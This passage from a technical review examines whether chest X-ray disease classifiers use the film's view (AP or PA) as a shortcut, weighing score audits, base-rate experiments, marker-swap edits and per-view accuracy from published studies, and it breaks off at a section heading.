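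The map divided each film into a grid of 49 squares, and the network's final layer gave a separate probability for each square. Across 100 films from the National Institutes of Health, an average of 35.7 squares per film were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, and no film had fewer than 21 such squares. Zech and colleagues concluded that the network did not need the markers. The map is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because each square in the final layer also combines information from a wide area around it, so a square over the lung may partly reflect a marker in the corner.

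Janizek and colleagues mapped the view itself, with a method that assigns credit to individual pixels. Their method, Expected Gradients, compares the film with other films from the training data:

credit for a pixel = average of (its value in this film − its value in another film) × slope

The slope is how much the network's output changes when that pixel changes slightly. The method blends the two films in random proportions, measures the slope on the blend, and averages the result over many films and blends. A pixel gets a lot of credit if it differs from the same pixel in other films and the output is sensitive to it.

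The maps assigned credit to the side markers and printed text, but also to pixels across the whole image, including those inside the lungs, so no single region identified the view. The maps are stronger evidence than the grid because they assign credit to the pixels themselves, although Janizek and colleagues assessed them by eye. They also cannot show how accurate the network would be with the markers removed, since a network may rely on an easy cue when it is present and use others when it is absent.

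The mistakes that Mitsuyama and colleagues found suggest that heart size is one of those other cues. Their network sometimes labelled a PA film as AP when the heart looked unusually large, and an AP film as PA when the heart looked small. Heart size is a sensible cue because AP films magnify the heart, but a classifier also needs it to detect cardiomegaly, so cropping out the heart would remove the evidence of that disease.

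The inverted greyscale at Mount Sinai changed every pixel, so cropping would not have removed it. Correcting the greyscale is simple once someone notices it, but Zech and colleagues noticed it only after their network had reached 100%. The positions of the shoulder blades and collarbones, and the contrast set by the beam's voltage, would also survive a crop that removed only the text.

Masking the markers is worth doing because it removes an easy shortcut and has little downside, but it can't be relied on to stop a network from telling AP and PA films apart.

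### Readable is not the same as used

These experiments show that networks can read this information from the image. A disease classifier must be able to read the view to use it as a shortcut, but the experiments don't show that a disease classifier does use it.

Janizek and colleagues trained a network to predict the patient's sex from CheXpert films, and its AUC was 0.9997, almost as high as the AUC for predicting the view. They then trained a network of the same design to detect pneumonia, and a small second network to predict the patient's sex from the pneumonia score alone. The second network did no better than chance. The same procedure did recover the view, so the pneumonia score differed between AP and PA films.

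Base rates probably explain this. In CheXpert, 2.39% of films of men and 2.42% of films of women carry the pneumonia label, so knowing the sex would barely reduce the loss. The rate differs nearly twofold between the views, so knowing the view would reduce the loss more, although a network can read both view and sex almost perfectly.

The sex result shows that the pneumonia scores of men and women had similar distributions, but it doesn't show that the network made no use of sex. A network could, for example, detect breast tissue and correct for the haze it casts over the lower lungs, and the scores might then match better than if it had made no use of sex.

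## Experiments on whether the disease score depends on the view

Janizek and colleagues could partly predict a CheXpert film's view from a single number, the pneumonia score a classifier gave it. This is better evidence of a shortcut than training a network to identify the view, because it shows that a disease classifier's output is related to the view. Other researchers have compared a classifier's errors on AP and PA films, or edited films and measured how much the score changed.

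### The score audit

The method amounts to an audit of the score, and it has four steps:

1. Train a pneumonia classifier on CheXpert films in the usual way, then freeze it so that it no longer changes.
2. Run films through the classifier and keep only the pneumonia score. The image, the network's features and the scores for other diseases play no further part.
3. Train a small second network, with three layers of 32 units, to guess the view from that one number.
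4. Measure the AUC of its guesses. A result of 0.5 means that the score says nothing about the view.

The second network can find patterns that comparing averages would miss. Suppose most AP films score between 0.2 and 0.4, while PA films score below 0.2 or above 0.4. The two averages could be the same, but a network can learn that a score between 0.2 and 0.4 usually comes from an AP film. Janizek and colleagues expect that any good measure of the difference between the two sets of scores would also work.

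They report an audit AUC of 0.756 for a classifier whose training films had pneumonia twice as often on one view as on the other. From their description, this appears to be the classifier trained on the full CheXpert collection, where pneumonia is about twice as common on PA films. The score therefore carried considerable information about the view. Whether that is a fault depends on how much information about the view a good pneumonia score should carry.

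### Two standards of independence

A score can be independent of the view in two senses:

- **Overall independence:** the scores have the same distribution on AP films as on PA films.
- **Same-label independence:** the scores have the same distribution on AP and PA films that share a true label. Films with pneumonia score alike in both views, and so do films without it.

A perfect detector fails the test of overall independence whenever the disease is more common in one view. For example, if 100 of 1,000 AP films and 20 of 1,000 PA films show pneumonia, a perfect detector could give 0.9 to every film with pneumonia and 0.1 to every other film. Among films with the same label, its scores don't depend on the view. But 10% of AP films score 0.9, compared with 2% of PA films. An audit that predicts the view from the score would guess "AP" for the high scores and reach an AUC of 0.54.

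For the score to be independent of the view overall, the detector would have to give the high score to the same share of AP and PA films. If it flagged 60 films in each group, it would miss at least 40 AP patients with pneumonia and wrongly flag at least 40 PA films.

The base rates determine how high an audit result can be without any shortcut. Pick one AP film and one PA film at random, and assume the detector has same-label independence. If both films show the disease, or neither does, the scores give no hint of which film is which. They help only when exactly one of the two shows it, and then only as far as the detector ranks that film higher. If *p* is the base rate in the view where the disease is more common, *q* the base rate in the other view, and *A* the detector's AUC for the disease, then:

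audit AUC = 0.5 + (*p* − *q*) × (*A* − 0.5)

With a perfect detector, the audit AUC can reach at most 0.5 + (*p* − *q*) ÷ 2, where *p* and *q* are the shares of AP and PA films that show the disease. In CheXpert, the pneumonia rates are 3.9% for AP and 2.1% for PA, so the limit is 0.509. In the external test films that Park and colleagues collected in Korea, about 67% of the AP films and 6% of the PA films showed Covid-19, so the limit is 0.80. An audit AUC of 0.756 would be no cause for concern on those films, but it is far above the limit for CheXpert.

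A score with same-label independence could produce 0.756 only if the pneumonia rates in the two views differed by at least 51 percentage points. The rates in the audited films may have been unusual, because CheXpert's own test set had only 8 pneumonia films, all AP, and Janizek and colleagues moved in 92 more. They did not publish the resulting rates by view. Still, a 51-point gap would be extreme, so the classifier very probably failed both standards.

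Janizek and colleagues aimed for a score that is independent of the view overall. In their diagram of how a film comes about, pneumonia causes symptoms, the symptoms influence which department sees the patient, the department determines the machine, and the machine determines the view. Each of those links may differ in another hospital, so a score that draws on the view may not transfer. For the sake of reliability across hospitals, they accept some loss of accuracy at the hospital that supplied the training films. In principle this loss is small for a rare label, because the two standards nearly coincide, but it would be large in the Korean data.

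Same-label independence requires true labels, and labels extracted from reports may be wrong more often in one view than in the other. Severity also varies within a label. If AP patients with fluid around the lung tend to have more of it, a good detector will score their films higher than PA films with the same label, even if it doesn't use the view as a shortcut.

### Changing the base rates on purpose

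To separate the shortcut from real differences between the films, researchers can change how often the label appears in each view and retrain the classifier. Janizek and colleagues adapted this method from Zech and colleagues, who had varied the pneumonia rate between hospitals. Janizek's group drew four training sets from CheXpert, each with 10,000 AP and 10,000 PA films, of which 1,000 (5%) were pneumonia films. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia films were split between the views, with the excess always on PA films.

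The researchers trained a classifier on each set, audited the classifiers' scores and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, whose films come from another hospital. The paper gives the film counts for the 100-to-1 set, and the other counts follow from the ratios. The limits come from the formula above, assuming the audited films had the same mix as the training films.

| Pneumonia rate, PA to AP | Pneumonia films, AP and PA | Audit limit without a shortcut | Audit AUC | Pneumonia AUC on MIMIC-CXR |
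|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 500 and 500 | 0.50 | 0.496 | 0.651 |
| 2 to 1 | 333 and 667 | 0.52 | 0.756 | 0.624 |
| 10 to 1 | 91 and 909 | 0.54 | 0.918 | 0.585 |
| 100 to 1 | 10 and 990 | 0.55 | 0.944 | 0.575 |

The 1-to-1 set is the most informative because its pneumonia scores did not predict the view, even though its AP films still came from sicker patients and still had magnified hearts and shoulder blades over the lungs. When the label was more common on PA films, the score did depend on the view, and the dependence grew with the imbalance, far beyond what pneumonia itself could explain. Of all the experiments on the view, this comes closest to showing that unequal base rates cause the shortcut.

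It also shows that a modest imbalance is enough for a classifier to learn the dependence. If the 0.756 does come from the full collection, that classifier learned it from unaltered hospital data.

The fall in accuracy on MIMIC-CXR is harder to interpret because two effects would each lower the AUC. A score that partly reflects the view will rank patients badly where the view is linked differently to pneumonia. The 100-to-1 training set also had only 10 AP films with pneumonia, so the classifier had little chance to learn what the disease looks like on a bedside film. MIMIC-CXR did not come with view labels at the time, so Janizek and colleagues could not test the two views separately.

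The last step of the decline, from 0.585 to 0.575, may be noise. The paper gives no spread for these four classifiers, but when the researchers trained their main classifier three times, its AUC on MIMIC-CXR had a standard deviation of 0.016. The total fall of 0.076 is much larger. The AUCs are low even with balanced views because the training sets were small, as CheXpert has few pneumonia films. The paper does not report how the four classifiers did on new Stanford patients, where the shortcut should have helped them.

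Janizek and colleagues also considered whether the dependence on the view came from starting with a network trained on everyday photographs, which already separates the views. They trained two networks from random starting values instead. The AUC of one fell from 0.783 at Stanford to 0.599 on MIMIC-CXR, and that of the other fell from 0.710 to 0.567, so leaving out the photographs did not solve the transfer problem. They did not report audits of these networks, though, and AUC can fall at another hospital for many reasons besides the view.

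### Pairing films across the views

*DDxBasis* (2026) describes a test closer to same-label independence. The classifier takes its features from a foundation model that the researchers left unchanged. For a disease that is more common on AP films, the test has two parts:

- **With the base rates:** compare AP films that show the disease with PA films that do not, and calculate the AUC.
- **Against the base rates:** compare PA films that show the disease with AP films that do not, and calculate the AUC.

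A score with same-label independence has the same AUC in both comparisons. The view-only guess ranks every pair correctly in the first comparison and wrongly in the second, so the gap between its two AUCs is 1. The chest classifier's gap was 0.225 (95% confidence interval 0.210 to 0.242). The researchers decided before seeing any results that a gap above 0.05 would count as reliance on the view.

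Each comparison fixes the label of both films, so this result does not depend on base rates the way an audit does. Severity can still contribute. If diseased AP patients have more extensive disease than diseased PA patients, the first comparison is easier than the second even for a detector that does not use the view.

*DDxBasis* also examined film rotation, which had a gap of 0.046, just under the threshold. Rotating a film leaves black corners, so the researchers filled them in to match the film's border. This cut the corners from 4.6% of the film to 0.2%, but the gap stayed about the same, at 0.051, so the classifier was evidently not using the corners. They chose rotation for this edit because it was the only cue they could change without altering the anatomy, and they made no such edit for the view.

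### Where the mistakes fall

A classifier that gives AP films higher disease scores should raise more false alarms and miss less disease on those films. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) found this pattern without setting out to study the view. They wanted an automatic way to find the kinds of image that a classifier tends to get wrong.

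Their method starts with a trained classifier and labelled images that were not used to train it. For each class, such as "no effusion", they record which images the classifier gets right and which it gets wrong. They convert each image into a list of numbers with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, because the classifier's own features may have memorised the training images. They then fit a linear support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that best separates the correctly classified images from the misclassified ones. The direction at right angles to this boundary runs from easy images to hard ones, and a new image's position along it predicts whether the classifier will fail.

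They first checked the method on photographs of faces, where they had strengthened a link between age and gender in the training data. Old women and young men, the groups that did not fit this link, made up 33% of the images but 89% of those the method flagged as likely errors.

One study applied its method for flagging hard films to ChestX-ray14, treating each disease as a separate yes-or-no question. In the "no effusion" class, the films it flagged looked blurrier and darker than the rest, and most were AP.

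| Films with no effusion | Share that are AP |
|---|---|
| All | 38% |
| Classified wrongly | 55% |
| Flagged by the method as likely errors | 60% |

The classifier got 12.6% of these films wrong. Combining that figure with the AP shares gives an error rate of about 18% on AP films and 9% on PA films. A patient without effusion was about twice as likely to get a false positive on an AP film as on a PA film.

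Poor image quality could explain some of this, since Jain and colleagues note that PA films are usually clearer. But poor quality should also make effusion harder to recognise when it is present, and the method placed AP films with effusion on the easy side. Raised scores on AP films would produce both results.

Infiltration showed the same pattern, although AP films were only weakly associated with errors in the healthy class. Mass showed the reverse, with AP films hard to classify when a mass was present. That would fit a classifier that had learned to associate masses with PA films, but Jain and colleagues did not report how often the mass label appears in each view. They show results for only these three labels, so the pattern may not hold for the other eleven.

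The findings agree with the label counts, since effusion and infiltration are more common on AP films in ChestX-ray14. But they have the same weakness as the paired comparisons as evidence for a shortcut, because a classifier that never used the view could make the same pattern of errors. An AP patient without effusion may have consolidation or collapsed lung that resembles it, and an AP patient with effusion may have a larger one that is easy to see.

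### Printed markers and shoulder position

The word PORTABLE on a bedside film is an obvious candidate for a shortcut. In *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, an essay from 2018, Zech shows heat maps from a classifier trained on ChestX-ray14. They use the same 49-square grid as his team's maps of hospital cues and give each square the value:

ln(probability of the disease from that square ÷ base rate of the disease)

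A square whose probability is twice the base rate gets 0.69, and one at half the base rate gets −0.69.

In the map for a patient with a very large heart, the squares over the heart had high values, as they should, but so did the squares over the word PORTABLE and the marker for the patient's left side. On another patient's film, from a fixed machine, the squares over the heart again raised the cardiomegaly score, while those around the side marker lowered it. In a third case, the classifier gave a pneumonia score of 2.4%, twice the base rate and higher than the scores of 88% of the films. The word PORTABLE, the side markers and the lower edge of the film raised this score, while the square over the suspicious patch in the upper right lung lowered it.

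Zech suggests that the classifier relied on such cues more for pneumonia than for cardiomegaly, probably because pneumonia is harder to see. The maps are a handful of examples and are as imprecise as the hospital maps. ChestX-ray14 does not record which films are portable, so he could not check how strongly the use of a portable machine was linked to each disease. The maps give reason to suspect that the printed word affects the score, but they do not show how much the score would change without it.

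Janizek and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about heat maps after comparing a standard pneumonia classifier with one they had trained to ignore the view. The second classifier's maps highlighted a lower corner outside the lungs less strongly, but the researchers could not measure from the maps how much either classifier depended on the view. They concluded that heat maps can suggest that a classifier depends on the view but can't rule it out.

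Researchers can measure the effect of a marker by editing the film and recording the change in score. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee did this in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), using Covid-19 classifiers that they built in the same way as several published ones. They swapped the text markers between a film with Covid-19 and a film without it, then scored both again. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size.

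| Edit | Change in log odds of Covid-19 | Effect on the odds | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film with Covid-19 receives the other film's marker | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 | None of 1,000 |
| Film without Covid-19 receives the other film's marker | +13.85 | Multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders of a film without Covid-19 moved to the top corners | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 710 | 4 of 1,000 |

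The last two columns follow from the published changes and *p*-values. The researchers tried the shoulder edit because shoulders tended to be at the upper border of the Covid-19 films and slightly lower on the others.

These are very large effects for edits that leave the lungs almost untouched, and the random patches show that the damage from cutting and pasting does not explain them. But the figures describe individual films, and we can learn little about the view from them. The 408 films with Covid-19 came from journal figures and websites, while all the films without it came from ChestX-ray14, so a film's source predicted its label perfectly, and a marker was a sign of the source. The researchers had also excluded supine AP films, which have the closest link to severe illness. The experiment shows that a classifier can rely heavily on a printed marker or on posture when either one predicts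 the label. It does not measure how heavily an ordinary classifier relies on the word PORTABLE within one hospital.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained a network to redraw films without Covid-19 to resemble films with it. The network made the lungs hazier, which is a real sign of the disease, but it often also changed the markers and the brightness of the borders. The classifiers scored the redrawn films as Covid-19. DeGrave and colleagues attribute the change at the borders to differences in positioning and view between the sources.

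Their classifiers lost about half of their predictive performance on films from Spanish hospitals, but a shortcut doesn't always cause such a drop. DeGrave and colleagues, like Mitsuyama and colleagues, found that networks trained to recognise the view also did well at other hospitals. If the view has the same link to a disease at both hospitals, the shortcut will keep working in an external test and the accuracy will look real. Zech makes the same point about portable films, since doctors order them for the same reason everywhere. An external test can expose a view shortcut only if the link between view and disease changes, as it does for pneumonia between ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert.

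### Changing the view and keeping the patient

The most direct experiment would have a classifier score an AP film and a PA film of the same patient taken at the same moment. Image generators can approximate this by producing a counterfactual film. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) describes a generator that summarises a film as a set of hidden variables, changes one recorded property, such as the scanner, and redraws the film from the same variables, aiming to leave the anatomy unchanged. Comparing a classifier's scores on the original and redrawn films shows how sensitive it is to that property. The study's pneumonia test used only PA films from PadChest, so it did not measure the effect of the view.

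*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) does change the view, but it trains separate disease classifiers for AP and PA films because the link between view and disease is so well known. When a PA film is turned into an AP film, the AP classifier scores the new film. The scores before and after the change therefore come from different classifiers, so comparing them would not show how a single classifier trained on both views responds to the change.

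A generator also learns from the same hospital films as a classifier. If most of the AP films in its training data show hazy lungs, it may add haze when it turns a PA film into an AP film. A higher disease score on the new film would then be correct, but researchers would mistake it for a shortcut. This risk is greater when changing the view than when changing the scanner, because a new view also requires redrawing the heart, ribs and shoulder blades.

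## Accuracy measured separately on AP and PA films

Researchers can check whether recognising the view helps a classifier by sorting the test films into AP and PA groups and measuring accuracy on each. This is simpler than redrawing films in the other view, which may also change the lungs in the image. All the films in a group have the same view, so recognising it cannot help the classifier rank them. If accuracy on AP and PA films together (pooled accuracy) is higher than accuracy within either view, some of the pooled accuracy comes from comparing films across the views.

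### The four kinds of pairs in a pooled AUC

In a mixed test set, the pairs of films that the AUC counts are of four kinds, and the pooled AUC is a weighted average over them. With *a* and *b* again standing for the AP shares among films with and without the label:

pooled AUC = *ab* × (AUC within AP) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) × (AUC within PA) + *a*(1 − *b*) × (AUC for diseased AP against disease-free PA) + (1 − *a*)*b* × (AUC for diseased PA against disease-free AP)

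For edema in ChestX-ray14, *a* is 0.88 and *b* is 0.39, which gives these weights:

| Film with edema | Film without edema | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AP | PA | 54% |
| AP | AP | 34% |
| PA | PA | 7% |
| PA | AP | 5% |

Both films have the same view in only about 42% of the pairs. More than half contain an AP film with edema and a PA film without it, and a classifier can rank those correctly by scoring AP films higher.

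Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.80 for each kind of pair, and its scores follow bell curves of equal width for films with and without edema. Adding a constant to the score of every AP film doesn't change the order of films within each view, so both within-view AUCs stay at 0.80, but the pooled AUC rises.

| Added to AP scores (standard deviations) | AUC within AP and within PA | Diseased AP against disease-free PA | Diseased PA against disease-free AP | Pooled AUC |
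|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.88 |

The pooled AUC peaks at a constant of about 2, which is also the shift that matches the odds ratio of 11.5 between the views. Training on these films should push a classifier towards this shift because it gives the lowest loss, but the shift does not make the classifier any better at telling two bedside patients apart.

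The effect reverses when the test films have a different mix. If 40% of the films were AP and edema were equally common in both views, the classifier in the last row would have a pooled AUC of 0.72, below its AUC in either view.

If a classifier's scores don't depend on the view among films with the same label, its AUC is the same whichever views the positive and negative films come from, so its pooled and within-view AUCs are equal. A pooled AUC above both within-view AUCs therefore means that films with the same label score differently in the two views. Either a classifier using the view as a shortcut or more extensive disease on AP films would cause this difference.

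### Published AUCs by view

Few studies publish an AUC for each view. *CLARiTy* (Statheros, Wang and Klein, 2025) trained a network on ChestX-ray14 and tested it on the collection's official test set of 25,595 films. Averaged over the 14 labels, the AUC was 0.808 on all films, 0.803 on PA films and 0.786 on AP films. A version that used larger images reached 0.825, 0.822 and 0.803.

In both versions the pooled AUC is higher than either within-view AUC, as in the worked example, but it is only 0.003 to 0.005 above the PA AUC. A small margin is expected when the AUC is averaged over 14 labels, because guessing from the view alone gives an AUC close to 0.5 for most of them. The margin could be much larger for edema or hernia, and the average would not show it.

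The same arithmetic applies to any feature that splits the test films into groups with different base rates, and the effect can be large. Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia classifier on films from both Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on the two sets of test films together, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on NIH films alone. Based on the published pneumonia rates, about 73% of the pairs that the AUC compares consisted of a Mount Sinai film with pneumonia and an NIH film without it. To reach 0.931 overall, the classifier must have ranked about 99% of those pairs correctly.

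Zech and colleagues then drew training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied the pneumonia rate at each. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled test films from the two hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the National Institutes of Health, the pooled AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. The Indiana set has only 39 pneumonia films, so the confidence intervals of its two AUCs are wide and overlap a great deal. But the gap between 0.899 on pooled films and 0.641 on Indiana films is far larger than chance would explain.

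Other studies compare the two views, and neither is consistently worse. *Detection and prioritization of COVID-19 infected patients from CXR images* reports an AUC of 0.88 on AP films (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 0.92) and 0.86 on PA films (0.80 to 0.92). The detector mattered much more, with an AUC of 0.72 for computed radiography, an older technology, and 0.91 for digital radiography. *MultiCaRe-Thorax*, which uses images from published case reports, found a gap of 0.030 between the views and suggested that heart magnification on AP films was the likely cause. Doctors choose unusual cases to write up, so this gap is weak evidence about ordinary films.

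*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of building a disease classifier on the same frozen foundation model, using MIMIC-CXR. The simplest used the model's final summary of the film, the second passed that summary through a small extra network, and the third combined features from several depths of the model. The third was the most accurate on all eight labels, with an AUC of 0.855 for pneumonia against 0.791 for the simplest.

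Differences between the views mostly shrank from the first method to the third, except for atelectasis. All three sets of features still identified the view almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.997 or more, so Gupta and colleagues conclude that strong encoding of an attribute is not in itself evidence of a shortcut. But they measured each gap against the AUC on the full evaluation set, which includes pairs of films from different views. If those pairs are easy, a view can fall below that benchmark even when its own films are no harder to classify than the other view's.

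### Sensitivity at one threshold

Pereira and colleagues published sensitivity by view, but not AUC. For each label, they chose the threshold that worked best on all films, applied it to both views, and counted how many films with that label the classifier flagged in each. The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The last two come from a simple model of base rates, explained after the table.

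| Label | Sensitivity, AP | Sensitivity, PA | Base-rate model, AP | Base-rate model, PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | 90% | 52% | 94% | 61% |
| Consolidation | 88% | 53% | 86% | 56% |
| Infiltration | 82% | 43% | 79% | 52% |
| Pneumonia | 79% | 55% | 80% | 58% |
| Atelectasis | 82% | 74% | 80% | 69% |
| Effusion | 84% | 83% | 84% | 76% |
| Cardiomegaly | 82% | 90% | 85% | 83% |
| Pneumothorax | 71% | 83% | 79% | 82% |
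| Pleural thickening | 66% | 80% | 66% | 80% |
| Fibrosis | 45% | 77% | 57% | 87% |
| Hernia | 55% | 82% | 71% | 90% |

The classifier missed nearly half of the edema on PA films and a tenth of it on AP films. Averaged over all 14 labels, the difference almost disappears, at 75% on AP films and 72% on PA films, because the classifier does better on AP films for some labels and on PA films for others.

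Pereira and colleagues conclude that the classifier does better on the view in which a label appeared most often during training. It may instead detect the disease equally well in both views but give higher scores in the view with the higher base rate. More films in that view, both diseased and healthy, would then pass the threshold.

The base-rate model works out what the second reading predicts. It assumes that the evidence from the lungs follows bell curves of equal width for films with and without the label, and that the classifier shifts its scores between the views by exactly the amount that the base rates justify. With the threshold placed midway between the levels that would suit each view:

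sensitivity = Φ(*d* ÷ 2 ± ln(*OR*) ÷ 2*d*)

The plus sign is for AP films and the minus sign is for PA films. Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value, and *OR* is the odds ratio for the label between AP and PA films. The distance between the two curves in standard deviations, *d*, is calculated from the label's pooled AUC. For pneumonia, *d* is 1.04 and the odds ratio is 1.9, so the formula gives Φ(0.52 + 0.31) = 80% for AP films and Φ(0.52 − 0.31) = 58% for PA films. Pereira and colleagues observed 79% and 55%.

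Both readings predict the direction of most of the gaps, so the sizes of the gaps are more useful for deciding between them. Infiltration has the widest gap, 39 points, even though the classifier had almost equal numbers of infiltration films from each view (47% were PA). Pneumothorax is less evenly split, with 64% of its films PA, but its gap is only 12 points. The base-rate model predicts a wide gap for infiltration because that label is the hardest to recognise, with an AUC of 0.72. When the lungs provide little evidence, the same difference in base rates moves many more films across the threshold.

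The model's predictions do not match all the results. Cardiomegaly is slightly more common on AP films, so sensitivity should be slightly higher there, but it was 8 points lower. More than half of the films with cardiomegaly are PA, which fits the explanation that Pereira and colleagues prefer. For effusion, the predicted gap is 8 points, but the actual gap was under 2. Sensitivity on AP films for cardiomegaly and pneumothorax was below what the base rates imply, perhaps because magnification makes normal and enlarged hearts harder to tell apart and a supine film can hide a pneumothorax.

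Some of the figures are also imprecise. For example, only about 33 AP films in the collection show a hernia, and the sensitivity on them had a standard deviation of 16 points across the five test folds.

Specificity would distinguish these two explanations. Training on more AP films with edema should improve both sensitivity and specificity on AP films, while a shift in scores should raise sensitivity and lower specificity. Pereira and colleagues do not report specificity or AUC for each view. Jain and colleagues' effusion classifier raised about twice as many false alarms on AP films as on PA films, which supports the shift, although that was a different classifier.

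### A Covid-19 classifier's errors by view

Bannur, Oktay and colleagues (2021) published enough detail in *Hierarchical Analysis of Visual COVID-19 Features from Chest Radiographs* to calculate both sensitivity and specificity. They trained a classifier on films taken at hospitals in Birmingham, England, during the first wave of the pandemic. It sorted films into four classes: normal, classic signs of Covid-19, indeterminate (compatible with Covid-19 but not specific to it), and other abnormalities. The labels describe what a radiologist would see on the film, regardless of swab test results.

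Bannur and colleagues tested whether the classifier could tell films suggestive of Covid-19 (classic or indeterminate) from the rest, using 400 films, about 100 from each class. It misclassified 80 of them. They then fitted a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the films by whichever recorded attribute best separates errors from correct answers. Among the attributes, which included the swab result, the view had the strongest link with errors.

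| Class | Errors on AP films | Errors on PA films |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7 of 39 (18%) | 1 of 61 (2%) |
| Other abnormality | 29 of 73 (40%) | 3 of 28 (11%) |
| Classic Covid-19 | 6 of 89 (7%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Indeterminate | 20 of 77 (26%) | 13 of 21 (62%) |
| All films | 62 of 278 (22%) | 18 of 122 (15%) |

Bannur and colleagues attribute the higher error rate on AP films to poorer images and to intensive care, where anatomy and positioning vary more. The overall difference is modest for a test of this size, since a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about 8% of the time.

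Most of the errors on AP films were false alarms, while most on PA films were misses, a difference that the totals conceal. Combining the classes gives a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 68% on AP films, compared with 58% and 96% on PA films. A shift in scores towards each view's base rate would produce this pattern, because 60% of the AP films and 27% of the PA films were suggestive of Covid-19.

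Sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.52 on AP films and 1.53 on PA films. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, these results correspond to AUCs of about 0.85 on AP films and 0.91 on PA films. AP films may therefore have been somewhat harder to classify, but the test included only 33 suggestive PA films, so the difference could easily be noise.

Part of the gap in sensitivity comes from the mix of cases. Indeterminate films, which are harder to classify, made up 64% of the suggestive PA films and 46% of the suggestive AP films. With the AP mix, sensitivity on the PA films would have been about 67%, closing roughly a third of the gap.

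A consultant radiologist, a trainee radiologist and a non-radiologist clinician labelled the same 400 films without any other information about the patients. They were correct on 70% to 78% of the films, and the classifier on 80%. On the 21 indeterminate PA films, the clinicians' error rates were 52%, 81% and 95%, and the classifier's was 62%. These films were difficult for everyone, so a shortcut cannot be the only reason the classifier missed so many.

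The comparison also does not rule out that the classifier relied on the view, because the clinicians could recognise the view too and may have been readier to suspect Covid-19 in a patient who was too ill to stand. The clinicians' errors suggest that the signs on these PA films were faint, and a prior belief about the patient, whether from training data or clinical experience, influences the answer most when signs are faint.

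### Harder images and sicker patients

A classifier can do badly on AP films for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. The images are harder to read, and bedside patients without the target disease often have other conditions that make them harder to tell from patients who have it.

Outlining the lungs and heart is a useful test of the first reason, because the task has no disease label and therefore no base rate to exploit. Gaggion, Mosquera and colleagues (2024), in *CheXmask*, used a network to draw these outlines on 657,566 films from five public collections. They could not check so many by hand, so they estimated the quality of each outline. The usual measure is the Dice score:

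Dice = 2 × (area that both outlines cover) ÷ (sum of the two areas)

The Dice score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, and calculating it requires a correct outline for comparison. Gaggion and colleagues estimated the score without one. They treated the network's outline on a new film as if it were correct, transferred it to a few similar films that experts had already outlined, and measured how well it fitted there, since a poor outline should transfer poorly. On films with known outlines, these estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the true Dice scores.

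The estimated quality of the outlines was higher on PA films than on AP films in all four collections that contain both views. Gaggion and colleagues cite the difficulty of positioning hospital patients and the cables and other objects that cover parts of the chest. They advise extra care when using AP outlines, for instance to calculate the cardiothoracic ratio.

The network's unfamiliarity with AP films could be part of the explanation. It learned from 911 films, and the films used to check the outlines came from the same set. If few of them were AP, both the outlines and the estimates of their quality would be worse on AP films even if the images were equally clear. There is also some evidence from human readers that AP films are harder to outline. Two physicians corrected the outlines on 50 films from each collection. Their lung outlines agreed least on CheXpert (Dice 0.962), where most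 frontal films are AP, and most on VinDr-CXR (0.983), a Vietnamese collection of only PA films. The collections differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The best evidence for the second reason comes from *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025). The study grouped patients not by film view but by pre-test probability, how likely a finding was before anyone looked at the film, and measured the AUC in each group.

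| Label | AUC, least likely quarter | AUC, most likely quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Edema | 0.900 | 0.812 |
| Consolidation | 0.854 | 0.778 |
| Atelectasis | 0.831 | 0.738 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.809 | 0.728 |

The classifiers were clearly worse among patients who were likely to have the finding. If AP patients are often in this group, as the label counts for edema suggest, AUC would be lower on AP films even if the images were as good as PA films. The classifiers could still be using a shortcut, because a cue that separates low-risk from high-risk patients also stops helping when everyone in the group has a similar risk.

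A classifier trained on only one view cannot use the view as a cue. Its accuracy should then show how hard that kind of film is to classify, provided that the AP and PA training sets are similar in size and quality. For a student project, *A Deep Learning Technique using a Sequence of Follow Up X-Rays*, Vijayaraghavan, Haddad and colleagues (2022) trained networks separately on AP and PA films from ChestX-ray14, using three successive films of a patient as input. They concluded that the networks generally did better on PA films, but the PA set had more than twice as many examples.

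Their results are too weak to answer the question. They shrank the films to 128 by 128 pixels, the AP examples came from only 440 patients, and many of the AUCs are close to 0.5. With one of their better designs, the PA network did better on seven labels and the AP network on six. A convincing study would need training sets matched for size and base rate, and networks accurate enough for differences between views to exceed the noise.

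If AP films are harder to read or come from sicker patients, the AUC falls on AP films but not on PA films. A classifier that uses the view as a shortcut has a lower AUC on both AP and PA films than on the pooled set, because the view can't help it rank films that all share the same view. In the results from Statheros and colleagues, the AUC is about 0.02 lower on AP films than on PA films, which suggests that AP films are harder. The PA figure is almost level with the pooled one, so a large shortcut is unlikely for the average label.

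### Why an external test can miss the shortcut

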